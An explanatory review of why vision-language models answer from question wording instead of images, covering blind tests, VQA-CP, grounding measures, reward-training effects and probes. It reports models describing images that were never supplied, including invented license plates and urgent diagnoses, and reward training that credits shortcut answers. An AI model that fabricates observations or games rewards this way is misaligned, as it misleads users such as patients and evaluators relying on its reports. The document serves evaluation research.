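# When multimodal models answer from the text alone: causes, tests and the use of reworded questions

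## What it means to answer from the text alone

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. Most combine a language model with an image encoder, and people use them to answer questions about photographs, documents and medical scans. The wording of a question also carries information, so a model can often answer correctly without using the image. If an evaluation reports only accuracy, these answers count as successes.

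*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of systems on yes-or-no questions such as "Is pulmonary edema present in this chest X-ray?" One system, MedGemma-27B-text, received the questions without the X-rays. It was right on 91.8% of 452 questions about findings that a radiologist had marked on the image. The correct answer to all 452 was Yes, so a program that always answered Yes would have scored 100%. The model scored high because it answered Yes to 92.6% of all the questions about whether a finding was present.

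The task here is visual question answering, which *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) defined as giving a natural-language answer to a free-form question about an image. The paper introduced the first large dataset for the task, with three questions on each of 204,721 photographs and ten people's answers to every question. A dataset becomes a benchmark when it has fixed test questions, reference answers and a scoring rule. In VQA, an answer earns full credit if at least three of the ten people gave it, two thirds if two did and one third if only one did. Many later benchmarks offer a few options or ask for Yes or No, which makes both scoring and guessing easier.

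A benchmark score means little without its chance rate, the score expected from random guessing or from always giving the same answer. Random guessing yields 25% on questions with four options and 50% on yes-or-no questions. Always giving the same answer to yes-or-no questions can score much higher or lower than 50%, depending on how often that answer is correct. On a second block of 1,400 X-ray questions, where Yes was correct for 650 and No for 750, MedGemma-27B-text scored 46.4%, while always answering No would have scored 53.6%. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on cases with and without the finding. Any constant answer scores 50% on this measure. MedGemma-27B-text scored 49.4% over the two blocks, and its score had to be near 50% because it received the same prompt whether or not the finding was present.

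A model that receives the image can still answer from the text alone, because nothing in the usual design forces its answer to depend on the image. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes this design. An image encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a learned projection maps these into the space in which the language model represents words. The resulting image tokens go in front of the question's tokens, and the language model processes the whole sequence to generate an answer. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model in the X-ray study, took in 578 more tokens with an image than without one, but it still answered Yes to all 2,513 questions for which it gave a usable answer.

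A model's language prior is the answer, or the probabilities over answers, that it would give from the text alone. A text-only shortcut is any cue in the question or the answer options that yields the right answer without the image.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of results like these tend to slide between three claims:

1. A question is answerable without the image.
2. A particular model answered it without using the image.
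3. The model cannot see, meaning that it cannot extract the relevant information from the image at all.

Answerability belongs to the question and the benchmark around it, whereas image use belongs to a model. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a separate quantity for each. Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the correct answer. The information that the image adds once the question is known is

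I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is uncertainty, measured here in bits. If a benchmark asks about edema only on X-rays that show edema, H(A | Q) is zero and the image has nothing to add. If it asks the same question equally often with and without edema, H(A | Q) is one bit, and all of it has to come from the image. No model appears in this formula. The second quantity, which they call grounding, describes a model θ:

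G(θ) = E[ KL( p_θ(· | Q, V) ‖ p_θ(· | Q, V′) ) ].

Here V′ is another image drawn independently for the same question, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. G is zero exactly when the model's answer probabilities do not change with the image. A benchmark can have an I near zero while a model tested on it has a G well above zero.

The table gives four constructed cases. Each row describes a question, its image and a hypothetical model.

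| Question and image | Does the text give the answer? | What the model does | Did it use the image? | Can it see what the question asks about? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What color is the fire hydrant?" (a red one) | Yes | Answers "red", but "yellow" when shown a yellow hydrant | Yes | Yes |
| "What color is the banana?" (a yellow one) | Yes | Answers "yellow" even for a purple banana, yet says "purple" when asked about "the object" | No | Yes |
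| "Is pulmonary edema present?" (edema, in a test set where every finding is present) | Yes | Answers "Yes" to every X-ray | No | Unknown |
| "Do the two circles overlap?" (they nearly touch) | No | Gives answers that vary with the picture but are right half the time | Yes | Apparently not |

The answers about the hydrant and the banana are equally easy to guess, but only the banana model answered without using its picture. Its answer about "the object" shows that it can use the picture.

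Researchers on text inference had already debated whether a model that could answer from part of its input actually does so. Their task is to judge whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained one model on the hypothesis alone and another on both sentences. On the SNLI dataset, the hypothesis-only model reached 70% accuracy and the full model 91%. They then took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. If the full model had been relying on the hypothesis, it should have kept its old answer. In five of the six kinds of label change, it gave the new correct label in 76% to 90% of cases, but in the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it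 did so in only 42%. The full model therefore mostly did not depend on cues in the hypothesis, even though they were often enough to predict the label.

That result came from one model family and two datasets. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, covered ten datasets, two of them with images, and concluded more cautiously that models sometimes rely on such cues, and that how much depends mainly on the data. Their other point applies to every text-only control (a model scored on the same questions without ever receiving the image): the control is a different model from the one under evaluation, so its score describes the dataset.

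The X-ray study has a similar case. On the 452 questions whose correct answer was always yes, Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model, changed 29.8% of its correct answers when the researchers blacked out the region a radiologist had marked. It changed only 3.0% when they put a black box of the same size in a far corner. The model was therefore using the image on a fair share of these questions, even though it could have answered them all correctly without it by always saying yes.

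Input reliance here means the degree to which an answer changes in the right direction when the non-text input changes. A changed answer alone is not enough to establish useful reliance. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the original X-ray was replaced with another patient's that had the opposite status for the finding, and 13.6% when the replacement had the same status. Its answers changed with the image, but hardly depended on whether the finding was present.

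A model can also fail to use an image that it is able to see. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, recolored objects in photographs so that the color contradicted the noun, as with a purple banana or a green stop sign. They asked six models about the color, once naming the object and once calling it only "the object". The models reported the color shown on 64% to 79% of the undegraded images, so they could see it much of the time. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by 0.04 to 0.09. Because the picture was identical in both versions, the difference must come from the word. The effect is modest, but some of the wrong answers came from models that had the right color available. Xie and Alanwar also cite Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who found that models encoded the image correctly and lost the information later, when weighing it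 against the prior.

Models also make errors because they misperceive the image. For example, they have trouble deciding whether two circles overlap. Xie and Alanwar list this among the signs that models neglect images, but weak vision seems at least as good an explanation, since the wording of the question hardly favors either answer.

### How a shortcut differs from a hallucination

Research on vision-language models mostly uses "hallucination" to mean describing visual content that the input image does not contain. For example, a model given a photograph of a kitchen might mention a kettle that is not there. Anyone who has the photograph can catch the error. A shortcut answer need not contain anything false, and most of MedGemma-27B-text's answers to the 452 X-ray questions were correct. Comparing answers with the reference key can therefore expose a hallucination, but it cannot expose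 a shortcut that produces the correct answer.

A related failure occurs when the image is missing altogether. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that leading models readily describe images that nobody supplied. The researchers distinguish these mirages, which assume an input that does not exist, from hallucinations, which add unsupported detail about a real one. They do not claim that models never use images. Mirages and shortcuts overlap, because a mirage can end in the right answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues offer the hypothesis that two mechanisms may produce such answers. The model may go straight from the text to the answer, or it may form something like an invented image internally and answer from that. They leave the causal tests to later work. Even without those tests, evaluators cannot treat a fluent description of a scan as evidence that the scan affected the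 answer.

### Question-only baselines and VQA-CP

This concern dates back to the start of the task, when Agrawal and colleagues released VQA in 2015. They told the people writing the questions to ask only things that require the image, and they also trained models that never received it. Always answering "yes" scored 29.66%. A network that read only the question scored 50.39%, and adding the image raised this to 57.75%. People scored 40.81% without the image and 83.30% with it. The network did better than people without the image (on a slightly different portion of the test data), probably because it had learned patterns in the dataset as well as common sense about the world.

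Those habits were strong. "Yes" made up 58.83% of the answers to yes-or-no questions, and "2" made up 26.04% of numerical answers. For questions beginning "Is there", the score was 86.50% without the image and 86.37% with it. Adding the image lowered the score on "How many" questions from 43.78% to 40.33%, but raised it on color questions from 33.37% to 43.53%.

A second version of the dataset, VQA v2, paired each question with two similar images that had different answers. This weakened the priors, but training and test questions still had similar answer distributions, so a model could still do better on the test by memorizing common training answers. To change this, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, pooled the existing training and validation questions and grouped them by opening words and correct answer. For example, all the "What color is the"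 questions with the answer "white" formed one group. They then assigned whole groups to either training or test, while making sure that nearly all the words in the test questions also occurred in training. In the resulting benchmark, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test, so a model that has memorized "tennis" should fail on questions that a model able to recognize skiing should answer correctly.

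Scores fell sharply for every existing model tested. The scores below are percentages on the first version of each dataset, with each model retrained on the matching training set.

| Model | VQA v1 | VQA-CP v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 35.13 | 8.39 |
| Question-only network | 48.23 | 20.16 |
| The same network with the image | 54.40 | 23.51 |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA challenge | 60.97 | 34.39 |

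MCB dropped about 27 points, nearly as much as the network that had no image, which dropped 28. But MCB's lead over that question-only network grew from 12.7 points to 14.2. This suggests that MCB used both the image and the prior, and that VQA-CP turned the prior from a help into a hindrance. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that a model relies on memorized answers, but it would be misleading as a test of whether the model can use the image.

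VQA-CP works only if the evaluator controls the training data, and no one can rearrange the web text from which a current large language model learned that bananas are yellow. Most benchmarks for multimodal language models also come with only an evaluation split, as Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They describe VQA-CP as addressing failures of training rather than flaws in the test set.

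The question-only baseline is still used, mostly as the blind test, in which evaluators run a multimodal benchmark with the image removed or emptied. A high blind score now has more possible causes. The 2015 network that read only questions had learned chiefly from VQA's own training set, while a large language model also has general knowledge. It can estimate the height of a refrigerator, for example, because refrigerators are similar in size. Brown and colleagues separate these knowledge-based shortcuts from statistical ones, which come from regularities in a benchmark's questions and answers. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. That score probably owes more to knowledge than to patterns in the test, because a smaller text-only model gained little from training on the rest of the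 test set's questions and answers. VSI-Bench, which uses templates to generate questions about space and objects in videos, has the older problem of statistical shortcuts, because over half of its counting answers are "2".

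## Why models learn to rely on the text

A language prior explains how a model can answer correctly without the image, but not why a model that has the image would still rely on the text. Part of the reason is that training starts with text and often rewards a correct answer however the model reached it. The rest lies in what happens inside a trained model when the prior and the image conflict. Some of the evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers changed the training data, the input or the model's internal state and observed the effect. Other evidence is correlational and does not establish the cause.

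### The language model comes first

Developers usually attach an image encoder to a language model already trained on text, then train the combination on images paired with text. When this second phase begins, the model can already give plausible answers to many questions, but it has not yet learned what the image tokens mean.

An experiment by Xie and Alanwar suggests how much such a head start matters. They used OpenVLA, a robot-control model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements, and fine-tuned it for 15,005 steps on ten simulated tasks in one scene. In every training image they painted a colored square in a corner, with one color for each task, so the square and the instruction both identified the task. They then combined the instruction for one task with the square for another. The model completed the instructed task in 92% of episodes, compared with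 93% for a control model trained without squares. When they made the instruction unreadable, the model completed the task indicated by the square in only 7% to 8% of episodes, compared with 3% to 6% for the control. The model had learned almost nothing about which color went with which task.

They argue that the pretrained instruction pathway already fit the data, which left little error for the square to reduce. The intervention shows that a model can fail to learn a perfectly predictive visual cue. It does not prove that pretraining the language pathway was the reason, because they did not repeat the intervention with a model whose language pathway was untrained.

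A model can also learn to rely on the scene instead of the text. In another set of tasks, each task had its own arrangement of objects, so a model could identify the task from the scene alone. A model of the same design, trained on these tasks, completed the scene's usual task in 97% to 100% of episodes and the instructed one in at most 1%, even when the instruction named another object in view. A second robot model, π0.5, followed the instruction in 28% of episodes. A model can therefore neglect either input if the other is enough for the training task, and how completely it does so depends on the training recipe.

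### Next-token training favors the cheapest route

In the second phase, the model usually learns by predicting the next token of a reference answer. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. Suppose a model is asked what color a banana is, and the question alone lets it give the correct answer, "yellow", a probability of 0.95. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.05, so reading the image perfectly could reduce it by no more than that. If the text leaves four answers equally likely, the loss is 1.39, and reading the image could reduce it far more.

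The same holds for a whole dataset. Once a model makes the best possible use of the text, images can reduce its average loss by at most I(A; V | Q), the information that the image adds about the answer when the question is known. A training set in which nearly every banana is yellow contains little of this information. The loss does not penalize a model for answering from the text, and pretraining has already taught it to do so. This argument follows from the loss function and is consistent with the colored-square experiment, but an evaluator cannot use either to determine how much a particular model neglects its images.

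### Rewarding only the final answer

Many developers then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model generates several responses to a question, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. A common version, GRPO, compares the reward r of each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

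Suppose a model gives eight responses to a question about a scan, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If four are correct, each of those four has an advantage of +1, even if two came from reading the scan and two from guessing based on the options. *ASTERISM* (2026) similarly argues that, for questions with several images, the GRPO update cannot distinguish an answer based on one image from an answer that combines them, because every token of a response gets the same advantage.

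In *MedVLThinker*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that medical models could gain more from this kind of training without images than with them. In separate runs, they trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, on text-only medical exam questions and on questions about figures from medical journals. They tested every model, with images, on six medical benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

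| Reinforcement learning on | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 49.14 | 53.50 |
| Text-only questions | 53.19 | 54.88 |
| Questions with images | 52.28 | 53.66 |
| Text-only questions, then questions with images | 49.72 | 49.77 |

The two training runs differed in more than whether they included images. People wrote the exam questions, whereas GPT-3.5 generated the image questions from figures and captions, and Huang and colleagues suspect that this difference in quality is the main cause of the result. The text-only run also made five passes over 16,512 questions, while the image run made one pass over 115,456. On VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, however, text-only training lowered the 7B model's score from 68.75% to 64.71%.

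A higher score after text-only training could also reflect better medical knowledge, which a model can properly combine with an image. The scores alone cannot show whether this happened. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, later swapped the images given to the 7B models and found that training with images had made the models' answers less sensitive to which image they were given.

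A cleaner experiment keeps the questions and the reward fixed and changes only the picture. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems, once with the real diagrams and once with plain gray canvases instead. When tested with real diagrams, the starting model scored 17.5%, the model trained on gray canvases 30.0% and the model trained on diagrams 41.3%. Training without visual information therefore produced 52% of the gain from training with diagrams. For the 7B model, the share was 78%.

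The gray-trained model still used images. When Ye and colleagues removed the diagrams at test, its gain almost vanished, and so did the gain of the model trained on real diagrams. A model can therefore need an image to answer correctly even though little of its improvement in training came from images. In separate tests, accuracy at reading a value at a marked point rose by about 14 percentage points with either kind of training, while accuracy at locating a named point hardly changed. In two longer runs with real diagrams, accuracy on the geometry problems rose to 43.6% and 45.3%, but accuracy at locating named points fell from the starting model's 45.5% to about 41%.

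Ye and colleagues then built a task in which a model could not earn the reward for a correct answer from the text alone. A typical question was "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?", and the point's position changed from plot to plot while the question stayed the same. Training on these plots for 100 steps raised the 7B model's accuracy on new, denser plots from 42.5% to 87.5%. After 30 steps, models trained on real plots scored 35 points higher on average than models trained on gray canvases, which had gained essentially nothing. Keeping the plots but adding captions that gave the answer cut the gain from 32 points to 12.

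These interventions are the strongest evidence about causes in training, since the reward rule stayed the same throughout. The model learned different behavior depending on whether it could earn the reward from the text alone. However, the evidence covers two sizes of one model, and the positive result comes from synthetic coordinate plots.

### Recognizing the evidence and still choosing the expected word

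A model can have a strong prior and still detect what is in the picture. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find the point at which the image loses its influence. Their models fill in a missing word in a caption. In one example, the caption is "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. The caption alone suggests "volleyball".

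To measure the strength of the prior, they first run the model on the caption without the image. They compare the word it chooses, w_text, with the correct word, w_gold:

p_ling = P(w_text | caption) / [P(w_text | caption) + P(w_gold | caption)].

The score is 0.5 when the two words are equally probable and approaches 1 as the model's own choice becomes much more probable than the other word. One caption describes a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman is "holding up to her __". The score for "nose" was 0.9981, meaning "nose" was about 525 times as probable as the correct word, "face", and the model answered "nose" even with the photograph. When the researchers changed "up to her" to "in front of her", the score for "nose" fell to 0.1481 and the model answered "face".

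They then divide the task into four stages and test the first three with separate yes-or-no questions about the image:

1. **Identifying the evidence:** "Is soccer being played in the image?"
2. **Identifying the relationships:** "Are the women playing soccer?" and "Are the men playing volleyball?"
3. **Excluding the misleading alternative:** "Are the women playing volleyball?" and "Are the men playing soccer?"
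4. **Deciding:** the original caption with its blank.

Fang and colleagues use the stages to diagnose errors and do not propose that models work through them in this order. They considered only captions that the model got wrong without the image. They called a case biased if the model kept its wrong word when given the image, and unbiased if it switched to the right one. The table gives the range of accuracy across four models.

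| Stage | Biased cases | Unbiased cases |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the evidence | 64–93% | 78–99% |
| Identifying the relationships | 74–89% | 89–98% |
| Excluding the alternative | 16–30% | 53–61% |

In most biased cases, then, the model confirms that the women are playing soccer but fails to deny that they are playing volleyball. However, the correct answer is Yes to every question in the first two stages and No to every question in the third. A model that tends to answer Yes, like those that did so for nearly every X-ray question, would show the same drop without using the image.

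The comparison between biased and unbiased cases is better evidence, because a constant tendency to say Yes would affect both. The two groups differ by 28 to 44 points at the third stage, but by only 6 to 15 at the first two. This is still a correlation, since the groups contain different images and captions.

The final decision accounts for fewer errors. When a model had correctly answered all the questions in the first three stages, it also completed the caption correctly in 90% to 96% of cases with a p_ling of at least 0.99, and in 93% to 98% of cases with a lower score. All five models tested were less accurate in the high-p_ling cases, but only by 2 to 8 points, and some of the groups have about 50 cases.

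Rewording the captions shows that wording can cause the final answer to change while the answers about the image stay correct. Fang and colleagues chose rewordings that lowered the prior, so their results don't measure how often this happens. Rewording also changes more than the prior. Fang and colleagues add that larger models often overcome misleading text in simple conflicts like these, so revealing the bias may take harder cases.

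Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, looked for a similar separation in the models' internal states. They showed ten models pictures of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue banana, and asked for the color. They also showed the models an ordinary yellow banana and measured how much the internal states differed between the two pictures. The difference was about as large when a model favored "yellow" for the blue banana as when it favored "blue", with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. A simple classifier could read the color from early layers about equally well in both cases. These measurements are correlational, but they are evidence against the idea that the models failed to detect the blue.

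They then copied internal states from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run. In the nine models tested, this changed 60% to 84% of answers from the color shown to the usual color. Copying only the states at the image tokens had most or all of that effect, and copying only those at the text tokens had almost none. The answer therefore depends causally on information at the image tokens.

However, this does not show why the original errors occurred, because the copied states carry evidence for yellow and turn correct answers into wrong ones. In a more direct test, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues pushed the states of three models toward the color shown, and accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points. This corrected some errors without new visual information, but most remained.

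### Ignoring the image or inventing one

Ben-Levi and colleagues studied whether a text-driven answer leaves a trace inside the model even when the image is present. They ran each question with and without the image. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words, they labeled the response given with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it could not tell without the image, they labeled the response given with the image "non-mirage-like". They set the remaining cases aside. The label is a rough proxy, because a model that correctly reads "red" off a picture of a fire hydrant would still count as mirage-like if it also guessed red without the picture.

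The researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times so that the question's topic wouldn't give away the label. They kept questions whose label changed with the wording while the image stayed the same. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the label from the model's internal activations. A linear probe on activations from the main path between layers was right 72% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for Qwen3-32B-VL, compared with 50% for guessing.

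As a text baseline, the researchers trained a Naive Bayes classifier on only the words of the responses, and it reached 65% and 52%. The activations therefore seem to contain information that the words do not, but the margin is modest. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark, the linear probe reached 68% and the text baseline 67%. When the researchers used all labeled examples instead of matched pairs, the text baseline beat the probe on every benchmark.

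Another probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and was up to 98% accurate. That accuracy is less impressive because the label depends on how the model responded without the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues base their two proposed mechanisms, answering from priors and inventing an image, on differences between benchmarks. The linear probes did best on VQA-RAD, where 98% of the mirage-like responses were to questions that, in GPT-5-mini's judgment, a person could not answer without the image. The share was 58% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, and 50% on MedXpertQA. They also measured how much the question's text helps a model, using the Prior Harnessing Index:

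PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?"),

where a* is the correct answer and Q the full question. For Ovis the mean was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. On VQA-RAD, the question's text made the correct answer less probable than the bare prompt did, yet the model still answered as if it had seen a scan. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this as a sign of an invented image.

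But the benchmarks also differ in answer format, which could affect how well a probe works. One of their results fits the proposal poorly. They trained separate probes on questions a person could answer without the image and on questions a person could not, expecting each set to involve mainly one mechanism, but accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. They reply that people and models may need the image for different questions. They did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed, so the evidence is correlational. If the proposal is right, removing cues from the text would reduce answers from priors but would not stop models from inventing images.

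### Is low attention to the image the cause?

One popular explanation is that models give too little attention weight to the image. These weights determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. *When Images Speak Louder* (2025) examined LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which represents an image as 576 tokens, about ten times as many as a typical question. Even so, the image's share of the attention drops sharply in the early layers and stays low, and it falls further as the answer gets longer. The paper recommends raising attention to the image.

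*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) offers some support. It describes training selectively on material for which the image is informative. The resulting model gave a larger share of its attention to the image in every layer than the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 7B did. It also resisted misleading text better and was similarly accurate on clean questions. Because the training changed both attention and accuracy on questions with misleading text, this does not establish that one change caused the other.

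Researchers have also changed attention directly, with mixed results. Fang and colleagues cite two studies in which amplifying attention to image tokens reduced hallucinations, and two in which manipulating attention did not necessarily remove the preference for the prior. They suggest that the model also has to exclude misleading cues. In the beach photograph, the volleyball is part of the image, so more attention to the image could strengthen the wrong answer as well as the right one. The blue-banana measurements give another reason to doubt that more attention is enough, because the models' internal states contained information about the color shown even when the models answered with the usual color.

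Not all models prefer text. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models passages that contradicted the models' own answers to factual questions, either as text or as a picture of the same text. On each of two datasets, nine models followed the passage more often when it came as a picture, usually by a small margin. They then gave the models a text and a picture that contradicted each other. Reversing the order of the two changed which one the model favored in 8 of the 13 models on one dataset and 6 on the other. Models may treat photographs or scans differently from these pictures of writing.

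Consistently low attention to image tokens would not explain such reversals, though it may explain the behavior of some model families better than others. The attention measurements described here come from LLaVA-1.5 models. Lee and colleagues tested two LLaVA models from the next version, and these were the only models in their study that favored text in every condition.

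## Taking the image away

Studying a model's attention or internal states requires access to its weights, and the cause of an answer can still remain unclear. A blind test needs only the answers and takes five steps:

1. Run every question with its image, and save the prompt, the settings and the raw responses.
2. Run the same questions with the same settings but without the image.
3. Sort the blind responses into answers, refusals, and empty or unreadable output.
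4. Work out the chance rate for these particular questions.
5. Report both scores, the chance rate and the difference between the scores. Compute the confidence interval by resampling whole questions, so that the two answers to each question stay together.

The result depends on what replaces the image, what the prompt says about it and how the evaluator scores refusals.

### What to send in place of the image

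The simplest option is to send the question without an image. Some evaluators send a gray or black canvas instead, which keeps the input format unchanged. On the geometry problems that Ye and colleagues used, the untrained 3B model scored 17.5% with the diagrams, 9.0% with a gray canvas and 6.8% with no image. The two scores without the diagrams differ by only about 13 questions out of 601, but the model appears to keep 51% of its original score with the gray canvas and 39% with no image.

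A model can also answer based on what it sees in a blank canvas. If the question is "Is there a dog in the picture?", the right answer for a gray canvas is No, but the answer key still refers to the original photograph. A model that reads the canvas correctly will therefore score below chance if most of the keyed answers are Yes and above chance if most are No, and neither score would measure its use of text-only shortcuts.

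Noise and partial masking are worse substitutes because they can leave much of the picture intact. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell to near chance without an image, but most models stayed well above chance when part of the image was blacked out or the image was mixed with noise. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, deleting 75% of the image tokens lowered the accuracy of two models by only about 3%. The remaining tokens may have carried information from the deleted ones, since the image encoder mixes information across the picture. Scores on partial or noisy images reflect how much detail a benchmark requires and should not be reported as blind scores.

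What replaces the image also affects whether a model answers "unknown". Lan and colleagues added this option and counted how often each model chose it.

| Model | No image | 75% of the image black | 75% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-12B | 0% | 9% | 78% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 5% | 81% |
| InternVL3-8B | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| LLaVA-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An evaluator would conclude that Gemma-12B usually detects when it lacks evidence if they tested it only with noise, but that it never does if they omitted the image.

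An unrelated photograph gives the model real visual content, so a changed answer may be a correct reading of the wrong picture. It also makes responses harder to classify. When Ahmed and colleagues had two people label responses, the labelers disagreed on 13 of 140 for black images and 46 of 140 for unrelated images from the same domain, such as another chest X-ray. Omitting the image is therefore the best default for a blind score, and a blank canvas is useful for a second run.

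### Whether to tell the model

An evaluator can remove the image silently, which Asadi and colleagues call mirage-mode, or tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess, which they call guess-mode. They compared the two with GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (college-level subjects). GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess-mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did better in mirage-mode in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in guess-mode in 5, and equally well in 2.

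The question and answer options were the same in both modes, so the text supplied the same clues. Asadi and colleagues infer that when the model behaves as though an image exists, it works differently and picks up patterns it does not use when guessing. This is possible, but the prompts also differed in other ways. The guess-mode prompt asked for a reason, and it told the model that the image was missing while still instructing it to use one. The comparison covers only one model.

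Whatever the reason, telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess can underestimate how many questions it can answer from the text. An evaluator measuring how much of a benchmark can be answered from text alone should test the model with and without that warning and use the higher score. To study what happens when an upload fails, the evaluator should use the version without the warning, because nobody will have warned the model.

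Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that models have learned patterns specific to particular datasets. Their main benchmark prompts also named the dataset, with and without images, so their blind scores may be higher than a neutral prompt would produce.

### Refusals and empty output

Suppose a model gets 100 questions with four options each and no images. It refuses 40 and answers 60, 30 of them correctly. Its blind score is 30% if refusals count as wrong, 50% if they are excluded, and 40% if each refusal earns the quarter of a point that a random guess would earn on average.

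Counting refusals as wrong makes a model that often refuses appear to depend more on images than one that always guesses, even if both have the same knowledge. Excluding refusals leaves only the questions the model answered, which are probably the easier ones, and the evaluator would have to recompute the with-image score on those questions. It is cleaner to require a choice in both runs, as most of the prompts used by Asadi and colleagues did, and to measure refusals in a separate run that allows them.

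Evaluations should count empty output separately from refusals and wrong answers. Ahmed and colleagues ran five commercial and open models on 4,751 questions from ten datasets, with and without images. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 78.9% of questions when the image was withheld and 38.4% when it was included. The 128-token output limit may be the reason, since a reasoning model can use up its tokens before it writes an answer. Counting empty output as refusal would make GPT-5.5 look unusually careful, and counting it as a wrong answer would make it look unable to answer without images. Excluding every question with an empty or unscored response in either run left only 805 questions for GPT-5.5, and these were not a random sample.

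In the same study, the five models averaged 6% on MMMU-Pro without images and 10% with them, although random guessing would score about 25%. A with-image score so far below chance points to a fault in collecting or reading the answers, so the small difference between the two scores is weak evidence of how much the images helped. Other evaluators can look for the same warning sign in their own results.

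Unreadable output can also distort scores when nothing is missing from the input. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), Gemma 4 E2B's accuracy on one mathematical task fell from 97.9% to 83.7% when the prompt also asked for a self-report. Excluding lost responses brought the score to 93.6%, so lost output accounted for most of the apparent drop.

### How often models describe absent images

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0 to test whether a model responds as if it can see an image that is missing, which accuracy does not show. It has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to license plates. They sent each question as text only, without further instructions. When a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added a request to answer from the image. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed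 uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

All the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had average rates above 60%. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common evaluation instruction, raised most of these rates to between 90% and 100%. Some answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro supplied a Texas license plate number. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

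The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, without providing the image. They made this request 200 times for each of five kinds of image, which were a skin mole, a heart recording, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but the model named a disease much more often. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an image fails to upload, the model could therefore make an urgent recommendation with no basis.

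Ahmed and colleagues suggest an explanation. Training never includes a question whose image is absent, so the model may fill the gap by averaging over the images that its training data make likely:

p(a | Q, no image) = Σ p(a | Q, v) · p̂(v | Q), summed over images v.

Here a is an answer, Q is the question and p̂(v | Q) is how likely image v is for that question, based on the training data. People tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, so the imagined image would tend to show disease. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one: the prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which suggests that there is something to diagnose. The experiment used only one model and one prompt wording.

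Mirage rates also depend on the judge. Ahmed and colleagues gave the same judging instructions to a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, and compared it with a judge that had information about what each image contained. The second judge classified 136 responses to black images as acknowledging the problem, but GPT-4o-mini counted 33 of them as mirages. For unrelated images from the same domain, GPT-4o-mini counted 134 of 190 such responses as mirages. The instructions were written for absent images, so they may work better on Phantom-0.

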